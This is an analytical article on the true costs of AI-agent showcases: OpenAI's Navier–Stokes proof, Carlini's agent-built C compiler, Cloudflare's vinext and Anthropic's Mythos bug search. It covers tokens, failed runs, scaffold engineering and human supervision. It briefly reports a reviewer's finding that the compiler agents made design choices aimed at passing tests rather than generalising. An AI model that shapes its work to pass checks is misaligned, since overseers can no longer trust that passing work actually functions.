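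Estimates of the cost of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, range from $2.7 million to over $40 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives token counts but no price. The company started work on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that other researchers had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems, using an internal model still in training.

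One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. It also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a newer version of the model when one became available. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

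OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes and 300 billion for all the problems it tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, prices the 300 billion at $15 million using GPT-6 Astra's public rate, which implies $50 per million output tokens. The calculation is then:

130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes

300,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $15 million for all the problems

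The token counts are plausible. If 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, each would have produced about 148,000 tokens an hour, or 41 a second, which is an ordinary speed for a large model. The real rate was probably higher, because many agents joined after the start.

The lowest estimate is based on computation instead of token prices. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that the agents needed 6.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, at a cost of $2.7 million. This figure is meant to cover the marginal cost of running the model on the problem, excluding training. Binder calls such estimates highly uncertain because the companies do not release the necessary data.

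At the other end, Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026) puts the cost of the 130 billion tokens at more than $40 million in its headline, but doesn't show how it calculated that figure. If only output tokens are counted, that is over $300 per million, six times Astra's rate. For comparison, LLM Reference, a catalogue of models and prices, lists Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

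| Basis of the estimate | Work covered | Total | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (Binder) | Navier–Stokes | $2.7 million | $21 |
| GPT-6 Astra's list price | Navier–Stokes | $6.5 million | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra's list price | All problems | $15 million | $50 |
| Mythos Preview's list price | Navier–Stokes | $16.3 million | $125 |
| No working shown (Latent Space) | Navier–Stokes | Over $40 million | Over $300 |

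Much of the spread arises because OpenAI has not published the number of input tokens or a price for the internal model, which it describes as significantly more capable than Astra. All the list-price rows in the table exclude the cost of input tokens.

Input tokens could raise the total considerably. Carlini's compiler agents read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote. At that ratio, the Navier–Stokes agents would have read 1.86 trillion. Opus 4.7's input price is a fifth of its output price, and cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input. With those ratios and Astra's output price, input would add $1.9 million if all of it were cached and $18.6 million if none were. The total would then be $8.4 million to $25 million. With Mythos Preview's prices and the same assumptions, it would be $21 million to $63 million. So $40 million is possible at list prices, but only with an expensive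 model and a lot of uncached input.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that executives told reporters it was in the "millions of dollars". If these figures refer to OpenAI's own cost, which neither article specifies, they could be consistent with a cost of $10 million or more at list price.

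The other 170 billion tokens were worth $8.5 million at Astra's rate. Some of them went on the Euler result, which probably cost little. A hundred agents working for 50 hours at the rate calculated above would produce about 740 million tokens, worth $37,000. That sum would be several times higher if the Navier–Stokes agents worked for only part of the 88 hours, but it would still be a small share of the $8.5 million. Most of the rest presumably went on problems for which OpenAI announced no solution that day.

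How much of this cost to count toward Navier–Stokes depends on the purpose of the estimate. The cost of the Euler solution clearly counts, since OpenAI gave that solution to the agents and chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of it. It is less clear whether to count the attempts on other problems. They contributed nothing to the proof, but OpenAI did not know on 1 September which problem its agents would solve, and a company that wanted to solve any one of the Millennium problems would have to expect similar losses. The better starting point is $15 million plus input for that company, and $6.5 million plus input for someone who already had the Euler solution and had settled on Navier–Stokes.

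Neither sum includes the cost of the earlier human research. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed over several years. A problem without such groundwork might cost more, or the same method might not solve it at all. TechSpot reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI called the effort "a very expensive process" but said that costs should fall as the company's systems improve.

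Navier–Stokes was also far from typical. Binder estimates that the computing that solved nine other open problems cost an average of $110 each, so the Navier–Stokes proof cost roughly 25,000 times as much. But the $110 covers only the successful attempts. A buyer estimating the full cost of a solution also needs to know how often attempts fail and what the failures cost.

### The expected cost of a success

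Suppose a buyer repeats a run until it succeeds. Each run has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in earlier runs. A successful run costs c_s and a failed one costs c_f. The expected total cost is E.

With probability p, the first run succeeds and the buyer pays c_s. With probability 1 − p, it fails. The buyer has then paid c_f and is back at the start, with an expected E still to pay. So:

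E = p × c_s + (1 − p) × (c_f + E)

Moving the E terms to one side gives p × E = p × c_s + (1 − p) × c_f. Dividing by p gives:

expected cost of a success = c_s + ((1 − p) / p) × c_f

The fraction (1 − p) / p is the average number of failures before a success. It is 1.5 when the success rate p is 40%, 9 when p is 10%, and 99 when p is 1%. At low success rates, the cost of a failed run therefore matters far more than the cost of a successful one.

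For the firm translating software libraries, p was 40% and every run cost $30, so the formula gives $30 + 1.5 × $30 = $75, the same as Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass. If the failed runs had cost $60 each, the result would be $30 + 1.5 × $60 = $120.

Failures often do cost more. An agent that finishes can stop, while one that is stuck may carry on until it runs out of time or money. In *Vero*, where agents had 90 minutes for each repository, the median unfinished run of GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting cost $53 and the median finished run $43. The benchmark has two modes. In one the agent writes both the code and the proofs, and in the other it receives the code and writes only the proofs. Across the two, this configuration completed 52 repositories in 86 runs, so there were 34 / 52 = 0.65 failures per success, and the formula gives:

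$43 + 0.65 × $53 = about $78

This is only an illustration, because the formula requires means and these are medians. The 86 runs actually cost $5,829, or $112 per completed repository. Medians don't reflect how expensive the most expensive runs were, so using them here leaves out nearly a third of the cost. Anyone who has the total bill can divide it by the number of successes. The formula is useful for working out how the cost per success would change if the success rate or the cost of a failure changed.

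A shorter time limit can make failed runs cheaper. Of the 52 repositories GPT-5.5 completed, it finished 48 within 45 minutes. Suppose the limit had been 45 minutes and this had halved the cost of a failed run to $26.50. With 48 successes and 38 failures, each success would have cost $43 + 0.79 × $26.50 = $64 instead of $78. But four fewer repositories would have been completed, and those four may have been the most valuable.

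The cost of failed runs can also be harder to measure than that of successful ones. *Vero* has measured costs for 121 of its 344 runs. The other 223 reached the time limit, and the system shut them down before they sent a final usage record, so the paper estimates their cost from how long they ran. A project that added up only its complete usage records would leave out most of its failures by accident.

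### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula assumes that a failed run is bad luck and that another attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is wrong when the task is too hard for the agent. In *Vero*, one repository contains 23 specifications for a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Four combinations of agent and effort setting each tried it in both modes, and all eight attempts proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the other six. The 17 describe a single use of the contract, while the six concern every state it could reach and need a kind of argument that none of the agents found. It would be unwise to budget for a ninth attempt as if it had the benchmark's average chance of success.

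An average success rate can understate the cost per success even when every task is solvable. Suppose that agents succeed 90% of the time on half of a firm's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 50%, which would mean two attempts per success if it applied to every task. But an easy task takes 1 / 0.9 = 1.1 attempts on average and a hard one takes 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the mean is (1.1 + 10) / 2 = 5.6 attempts. At $30 a run, each task costs $167 on average, not $60.

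The $60 is what the firm would pay per success if it gave every task one attempt and abandoned those that failed. Nine in ten of its successes would then be easy tasks. The table compares this policy with two that allow more attempts per task.

| Policy | Share of tasks solved | Runs per solved task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 50% | 2.0 | $60 |
| Up to three attempts | 64% | 3.0 | $90 |
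| Repeat until solved | 100% | 5.6 | $167 |

The agent and the price of a run are the same in all three rows. A showcase's figure of $60 per solved task reflects whichever tasks turn out to be easy, while a firm that needs all its tasks done has to plan for $167 per task. The gap widens quickly if some tasks are harder. If the success rate on the hard half were 1%, the average success rate would fall only slightly, to 45.5%, but the mean number of attempts would rise to about 51.

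Retrying a task that has no chance of success until it is solved would cost an unlimited amount, so any real policy needs a point at which to give up. Every agent failed on the same ten of the 43 repositories in *Vero*, in both modes. Those ten accounted for 23% of total spending, about $3,100 out of $13,500. Since nobody could have identified all ten beforehand, that money is part of the cost of the repositories the agents did complete.

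The Navier–Stokes project does not fit the formula. OpenAI used many groups of agents and carried ideas from one group to another, so the groups that did not find the proof may still have contributed to it and can't be treated as independent failed runs. Since there is no sensible value for p, the project has to count as one large run with one success.

### The fifty-dollar run

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD for security flaws had a very low success rate. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, reports that the thousand or so runs cost just under $20,000 in total, and that the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. Others have quoted only the smaller figure, as in an article called *Claude Mythos*, subtitled "The $50 Discovery That Changed Cybersecurity Economics".

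The successful run cost $50 and the average run about $20, so the successful one may well have cost more than most. The $50 looks cheap only because it leaves out the other 999 runs. With p at one in a thousand, the formula gives $50 + 999 × $20, or about $20,000.

The $50 run that found the flaw could be identified only in hindsight. To pay for that run alone, a buyer would have had to know in advance which of the thousand to start, and anyone who knew that would already have had much of the information the search was meant to provide. The $50 figure may be a fair estimate of the cost of finding the same flaw again with a good hint about where to look, but it is a poor guide to the cost of finding the next one.

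The $20,000 is also an uncertain estimate of what another such search would cost, because one success in a thousand runs is compatible with a wide range of success rates. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. At $20 a run, the expected cost of finding a flaw like this one could then be from about $3,600 to $790,000. Counting the lesser findings as well gives a more reliable number, because it does not depend on a single lucky run. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost was $500 each.

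The number of runs also matters for judging the model, because a team can find more flaws either when its model succeeds more often or when it pays for more attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* raises the second possibility about the rise in reported flaws after Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to the model involved up to $100 million in usage credits, so part of the rise may reflect the extra spending. Readers need the number of runs or the total cost, as well as the count of flaws, to tell the two explanations apart.

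### Runs that never reach the accounts

The runs most likely to be left out of the cost are those that took place before the one the makers describe. Teams usually start with dry runs to find out whether the tools work and whether the agent understands its instructions. Tokens used in these runs are billed at the same prices. In *Vero*, preparing and testing each repository cost about $60 in model usage, or roughly $2,600 for all 43. The best configuration's main evaluation cost $2,865, so preparation nearly doubled the model bill for anyone who wanted only that result. Preparation added 19% to the cost of all eight evaluations in the paper, which was about $13,500. The 43 do not include repositories that the team translated and checked but did not bring up to the standard for release.

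Some runs are intended for publication but turn out to be unusable. Kapoor and Stroebl paid for a set of customer-service evaluations, then discovered that one scaffold had leaked information about the test to the agent. They excluded that scaffold's results from their analysis, but the runs had already cost what they describe as a significant amount. They disclosed the problem, but someone presenting a showcase could easily publish only the rerun and its price.

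Published costs also often omit attempts with earlier models, as with Carlini's compiler. Whether to include them depends on which of the three cost questions is being asked. They count towards the original project's full cost if they helped the makers write better tests or choose a feasible goal, but not towards the cost of an exact repeat, which would start with the newer model. If a team tries the same project with each new model and the fourth succeeds, the fourth bill is a reasonable estimate of what the project costs now, but it leaves out what the team spent on the three earlier attempts to find out whether the project was possible.

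Waiting can be expensive because an agent resends its history to the model each time it checks whether a slow test has finished, even if the test is still running. An agent with a 60,000-token history that checks every five minutes sends 17.3 million tokens a day. At Opus 4.7's rates, that costs about $9 if the history is still in the provider's cache at each check, and $86 if it has expired. In the App Store experiment, such checks made up nearly the whole bill. A short conventional program could do the checking for almost nothing and start the agent only when something had changed.

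Makers may also pay for other models to monitor the agents. OpenAI reports that it monitored and isolated its agents throughout the Navier–Stokes effort, but it doesn't report what the monitoring cost or whether the 300 billion tokens include it. If a second model reads everything the agents write, it takes in at least as many tokens as they produce. Reading 300 billion tokens at the $10 per million assumed above for Astra's input would add $3 million to the list price.

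## The engineering of scaffolds and tests

Providers count every token, but few engineers record the hours they spend on prompts, tests and permissions. S, the cost of engineering the scaffold, is therefore usually a guess. Carlini's C compiler is a good case to estimate carefully, because Carlini described the work in detail and published the source code.

### What Carlini built for the compiler

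The 16 agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, at about $10 in tokens per session. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. Carlini reports that the result can build a working version of Linux for three processor families.

A script of a few lines kept the agents going. Whenever a session ended, the script started another with the same prompt, an instruction to break the problem into small pieces, track progress and continue until the compiler was perfect. Each session began in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment) with no memory of earlier sessions, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes for the next agent. No agent directed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to pick another.

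Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. Carlini looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. The tests also had to suit a language model. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the tests print a few lines and send the rest to log files. Claude cannot tell how much time has passed and will spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can notice when something that used to work has broken. The samples differ between agents so that together they cover everything. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration, a system that automatically tests every change before accepting it.

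The hardest problem was keeping 16 agents doing useful work. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. But the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one huge program, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used free C compiler. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files in the remainder had not triggered the bug. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again. If one file in 1,024 triggers a bug and each test rules out half of the remaining files, ten tests will find it. Agents with different random selections could work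 on different bugs at the same time.

The project used about $1,400 of tokens a day on average, so a day when 16 agents did the work of one wasted roughly $1,300. If the GCC script took Carlini a full day at $100 an hour, it cost $800 and paid for itself within a day of use.

### Pricing hours that nobody recorded

Carlini does not say how many hours he worked, so any figure for S rests on assumptions. The table uses $100 an hour, as in the earlier examples, and $300, which may be closer to what a senior researcher costs a leading AI company.

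| Assumed time on the environment | At $100 an hour | At $300 an hour | Total with $20,000 of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours (two hours per working day) | $2,000 | $6,000 | $22,000–$26,000 |
| 80 hours (full time for two weeks) | $8,000 | $24,000 | $28,000–$44,000 |
| 240 hours (full time, plus four weeks on earlier versions) | $24,000 | $72,000 | $44,000–$92,000 |

The first row looks low for the amount of work Carlini describes, although Claude may have written some of the scripts. The third row allows for the possibility that Carlini reused some tests from attempts at the same project with earlier Claude 4 models. At $100 an hour, the human cost exceeds the token bill after 200 hours, and at $300 an hour, after 67. Carlini also thanks eight colleagues by name and "many other people across Anthropic", whose time would add to the human cost.

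Carlini worked some of these hours while the agents were running, because he wrote new tests in response to their mistakes. An accountant could count those hours as scaffold engineering or as supervision, but not both.

The written instructions are another unknown. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, points out that Anthropic released the compiler's source but not the prompts. He suspects that the prompts contain a lot of detailed guidance from somebody who knows compilers well. Carlini says the design brief specified some features, such as a particular form of intermediate code, and left the agents to work out how to implement them. Publishing the prompts would show how much guidance they contain and let others estimate how long they took to write.

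### What the compiler could not do

Claude's compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, which begin in an old 16-bit mode. Its own code for that step is over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so it calls GCC instead. It does not need GCC for this step on the other two processor families. The agents had only begun work on an assembler and a linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into an executable file. Both still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's versions in the demonstration video.

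The compiler produces programs that run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Jones found that at least one of the compiler's optimisations does nothing, although the code for it exists. Carlini adds that the compiler cannot yet build every project and is not a drop-in replacement for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues mention users' complaints that it failed to compile even a "hello world" program, the traditional first exercise, without extra set-up.

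Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and calls that remarkable. But he also finds design choices aimed at passing the tests, and concludes that the compiler will not generalise well beyond them. If he is right, Carlini's tests largely determined how capable a compiler the $20,000 bought.

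Completing the missing parts would not have been a small additional expense. Carlini tried hard to fix several of them, but new features and fixes frequently broke what already worked. With that model and scaffold, a full replacement for GCC might have been impossible no matter how much was spent on tokens.

### Vinext and work inherited from others

In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, spent a week directing Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner puts the cost at about $1,100 in tokens, over more than 800 sessions. The new framework, vinext, covers 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers.

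Faulkner's set-up work was modest. It included a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, automatic tests on every change, and agents to review the code. Much of the rest already existed. Next.js has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, some of which Vinext copied directly. Vinext also runs on Vite, a tool that does much of the difficult work of turning source code into a website. Faulkner says the project would not have gone nearly as well if the documentation, the tests, Vite or a capable model had been missing.

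Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Vinext has about 67,000 lines of code, while the core of Next.js has 194,000 and its tests another 308,000. The human-written tests are therefore more than four times as long as Vinext, which the agents wrote.

| | Built for the project | Inherited |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Loop, task locks, test scripts, continuous integration, comparison with GCC | Compiler test suites, GCC, Linux and other programs to compile, published knowledge of compiler design |
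| Vinext | Architecture plan, automatic checks, review agents, some new tests | Next.js documentation and tests, a second test suite from a related project, Vite |

The inherited tests cost Cloudflare nothing and would be free in an exact repeat of the project, but a team whose task had no such tests would need to write them. Vinext has more than 2,080 tests, and Faulkner does not say how many came from elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 did, and that an engineer would take half an hour to write each one from scratch. That is 500 hours, or $50,000 at $100 an hour, about 45 times the token bill. If agents drafted the tests and an engineer spent five minutes confirming that each described the right behaviour, the engineer's time would still cost about $8,300.

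The sensible price for the inherited work is the cost of replacing the part that the project used, not the original cost of the whole. Some commentators compared the agents' two weeks on the compiler with the 37 years that people have worked on GCC. Steve Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that GCC fully worked in 1987 for the C language of the time and then evolved with the language and the hardware, according to InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*. Carlini's agents needed a reference that could compile Linux correctly, and most of what GCC's developers did over those decades was irrelevant to that.

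Some inherited knowledge comes from the model's training. Carlini's agents had no internet access, and he calls the result a clean-room implementation, meaning one written without copying from an existing program. Lattner thinks Claude had nevertheless learned from the source code of GCC and LLVM in training and in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. This knowledge costs nothing extra per project, but it is richest in fields such as compilers, where people have published working code for decades.

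Inherited tests can also leave important things out. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026), a review by a security company, lists 24 flaws that its author checked by hand, four of them critical. One could show a visitor's private data to another visitor when two requests arrived at once. The tests missed it because they sent one request at a time. Another flaw broke a rule about storing personal pages. According to Hacktron, the developers of Next.js adopted this rule after real incidents but never added it to the documentation or the tests. Cloudflare fixed the flaws, but the $1,100 does not include the cost of finding or fixing them. Gergely notes that the "production" use Cloudflare advertised was a beta site.

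Existing tests may not always be free to reuse. SQLite's developers publish the database's core tests but sell access to the most thorough set. Gergely suggests that other companies could keep their tests private to make their products harder to copy. A team that needed such tests for an agent project would have to buy them or write its own.

### Five months of engineering at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the opposite kind of account, which gives engineers' time but no token bill. From late August 2025, a small team built an internal software product and let the company's coding agent, Codex, write every line, including the tests and the scaffold. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes).

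The team grew from three engineers to seven during the work. Three people working full time for five months is about 2,600 hours, or $260,000 at $100 an hour. Seven would have cost about $607,000. Labor therefore cost between $173 and $404 per merged change, excluding tokens. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long, but the team did not run a comparison.

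The engineers spent most of that time making it possible for the agents to work. Progress was slow at first because, in Lopopolo's words, "the environment was underspecified". When an agent failed, the engineers asked what tool or rule was missing and had Codex add it. Later the bottleneck was how much people could check, so the team let each agent start its own copy of the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs.

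In one case, the engineers replaced a recurring cost with a fixed one. Agents copy the patterns in existing code, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. For three engineers, that is about 104 hours a month, or $10,400. The team then wrote its standards down as rules and set agents to look for violations and propose repairs, most of which an engineer can review in under a minute. If writing the rules took 80 hours, the team recovered that cost in less than a month, not counting the extra tokens. Lopopolo warns that others should not expect the same level of autonomy without a similar investment.

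### Spreading the fixed cost

A scaffold that serves many projects costs little per project. If F is the fixed cost, N the number of accepted results that share it, and v the marginal cost of each, then:

average cost per accepted result = F / N + v

The effect of reuse depends on how large F is compared with v. The next table applies the formula to a project like the compiler, with 80 hours of engineering, and to one like vinext whose makers have to write 1,000 tests themselves. To keep the comparison simple, v covers only tokens.

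| Results sharing the fixed cost (N) | Like the compiler (F = $8,000, v = $20,000) | Like vinext without inherited tests (F = $50,000, v = $1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28,000 | $51,100 |
| 10 | $20,800 | $6,100 |
| 100 | $20,080 | $1,600 |

In the compiler column, reuse can save at most 29%. In the other column, nearly the whole cost depends on N, so assuming a large enough N can make the tests look almost free. It is safer to count only uses that have happened or are definitely planned. N also depends on the purpose. It is 1 for someone who wants one C compiler, but Carlini uses the compiler project to test each new Claude model, and for that purpose N is the number of models tested.

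Some parts of a scaffold are more reusable than others. A loop and a set of task locks will work for almost any software project, but a compiler test suite is useful only for compilers. Suppose the general part costs $3,000, the tests for each new domain cost $5,000, and each result costs another $500. If a firm produces 40 results in one domain, the average cost per result is $75 + $125 + $500 = $700. If it spreads the 40 results over 20 domains, only two results share each set of tests, and the average rises to $75 + $2,500 + $500 = $3,075. If the general part were free, the average would still be $3,000.

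*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website about OpenAI's post, suggests that large organisations could share templates for scaffolds. Teams could then share the general part of a scaffold, and perhaps some of the domain part if they build similar products. The commentary also cautions that a scaffold can capture only part of what an experienced developer knows.

### How much scaffolds still add to newer models

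The general part of a scaffold seems to matter less for success than it used to. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles published results on fixing real software problems. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the success rate ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, it ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range mixes two models, so the effect of the scaffold alone may be smaller than 4.4 points.

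Scores also vary by chance from one run to the next, and most comparisons of scaffolds ignore this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. Switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every scaffold, including one that gives the model only a command line.

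There were exceptions. The scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with one model, apparently because it does not prompt a model to continue when a length limit cuts off its answer. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of those scaffolds. The benefit of tuning a scaffold to one model may therefore not carry over to another.

The choice of scaffold can still greatly change the token bill. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and OpenCode sends 7,000. With Opus 5.5, the average cost of an attempt differed by less than 10% between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three other models on 642 tasks and attributes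 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, but one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) measured a 40-fold gap in a test on 50 tasks. Engineering time spent on a general scaffold may therefore be more valuable for saving tokens than for solving extra tasks.

Scaffolds matter more when a model is weaker or works under tighter limits. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time. With a scaffold that shortened older tool output and reacted when the agent got stuck, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, switched individual parts of a scaffold on and off for four models. A tool for keeping an explicit plan helped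 the weaker models solve more tasks but cost more to run. For the stronger models, it mainly saved money by cutting out repeated checks.

Work at Anthropic, published in March 2026, shows the same shift within one project. An engineer gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program to make video games. A single agent produced an application whose games did not respond to the controls. A scaffold with separate agents for planning, building and testing cost over 20 times as much in tokens, and its games worked. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could remove the part of the scaffold that divided the work into short stages. The testing agent was no longer needed for easier work, but it still found missing features in harder work, such as a music program that took four hours and $124 to build. The engineer expects developers to keep building new scaffolds for tasks at the edge of what models can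 do. If so, each scaffold will lose value as new models arrive, and S for the most ambitious showcases may not fall much.

Little can be learned from these comparisons about the work that took most of Carlini's effort. SWE-bench tasks come from established projects whose developers had already written tests and documentation, and the benchmark supplies the final grading. All of this stays the same when one general scaffold is swapped for another. None of the studies measures what happens when an agent starts on a problem for which nobody has written tests.

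Agents can reduce this cost too. Codex wrote the tests for OpenAI's product, and Claude wrote some of vinext's. Agents are most useful for testing when a working program already exists, because they can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. For a new product, a person still has to decide what the correct result is. Gergely estimates that AI made the work on vinext at least 100 times faster, but cites an average self-reported gain of about 10% among developers. He suspects the gap exists because tests can verify some tasks and not others. Both figures are rough, and self-reports are a weak measure. Still, vinext's $1,100 is a more reliable guide to the cost of rewriting well-tested software than of writing something new.

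## The human supervision behind "autonomous" runs

H, the cost of human supervision, includes the time people spend watching the agents and stepping in. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof does not give those hours. Developers also call runs "autonomous" despite very different kinds of human help, so readers need to know what people did as well as how long it took.

### Permission, repair, direction and substance

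An intervention is any human action during a run that changes what the agent does or can do. Some interventions give permission, meaning access or authority the agent lacks, such as a login, a legal approval or a larger budget. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), for example, an agent works out how to improve the training of another model and drafts each training run, but a person has to approve the launch. Other interventions are repairs, which get the equipment working again, for instance by restarting a crashed process. People can also give direction by choosing which problem or approach to pursue, or supply substance, which is part of the answer itself, such as the key idea or a bug fix.

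Permission and repair do little to weaken the claim that an agent did the work, because something like a login doesn't help it figure out how to build a compiler. Direction weakens the claim more, because an agent that received substantive help might not manage a comparable task without someone equally expert. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to record when, why and how people intervene. In their App Store experiment, only one of the five interventions made up for a failure by the agent.

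The number of interventions alone doesn't show how much the supervision cost. The table shows three invented projects with five interventions each, in which an engineer costs $100 an hour and a specialist costs $300.

| What people did | Time stepping in | Time watching | Cost of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five logins | 10 minutes | None | $17 |
| Five restarts, with an engineer on watch all day | 1 hour | 7 hours | $800 |
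| Four logins, and one new idea from a specialist | 1 hour 38 minutes | None | $463 |

The project with the restarts has the most expensive supervision, although the agent did all the intellectual work. Most of the $800 pays for hours when the engineer only watched, which a list of interventions would omit. The project with the specialist's idea costs less, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone. Even a two-minute login can delay a project if the agent asks for it at midnight and waits until morning.

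### What people did in the Navier–Stokes project

Most of the human help OpenAI describes in the Navier–Stokes project was direction. People chose the problems, and after the Euler result they moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They had assigned the proof and disproof versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups, so they did not commit the project to one answer at the outset. To share ideas between groups, they had Codex combine the most useful insights from each, and the group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. People also gave permission to use the extra agents and the newer model.

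The Euler solution and the shared insights were mathematical content, but agents had produced them. People decided what to pass on and when, though Codex did some of the sorting. Quanta Magazine calls the agents autonomous and, in the same sentence, says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's account, in which agents did the mathematics and people decided where to use the computing power.

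The project is much weaker evidence that agents could have run the whole effort. Nobody knows whether they would have abandoned the other Millennium problems at the right moment. Some groups had worked on Navier–Stokes before the Euler solution existed, but OpenAI doesn't report how far they got, so outsiders cannot estimate how much the later guidance helped.

There is also a dispute about whether other people supplied some of the substance. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the Euler equations. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted the method they were using on the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved Euler independently, by totally different means. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does follow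 a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it offered to show them all the prompts. The claim of autonomy would be much weaker if a prompt had contained the method, which others could check if OpenAI published the prompts.

The rumour that set off the project probably helped too, though less directly. Hearing that somebody else has solved a famous problem is a good reason to spend more on it, and OpenAI's agents did not have to find that reason themselves.

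Supervision probably added little to the total cost. Ten people working ten hours a day for the five days from 1 to 5 September, at $300 an hour, would have cost $150,000, or about 2% of the $6.5 million in output tokens at Astra's list price. Fifty people would have cost about 12%. But the supervisors spent those hours deciding where to put thousands of agents, and if they had decided differently, OpenAI might have spent a similar amount without getting a proof.

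### Encouragement and advice

In March 2026 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a problem that one of Papailiopoulos's students had failed to solve a couple of years earlier. *Can You Train a Computer?*, published under the name dimitrisp, describes the experiment. More or less by accident, the agents received different amounts of direction and substance, so comparing them is one way to learn what each is worth.

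The aim was to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to work as a very simple computer. The computer has a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or less. Given enough memory, this is enough to write any program. The network had to carry out one instruction per pass. To succeed, it had to score 99% on tests that included complete programs that were not in its training data, such as multiplication and square roots.

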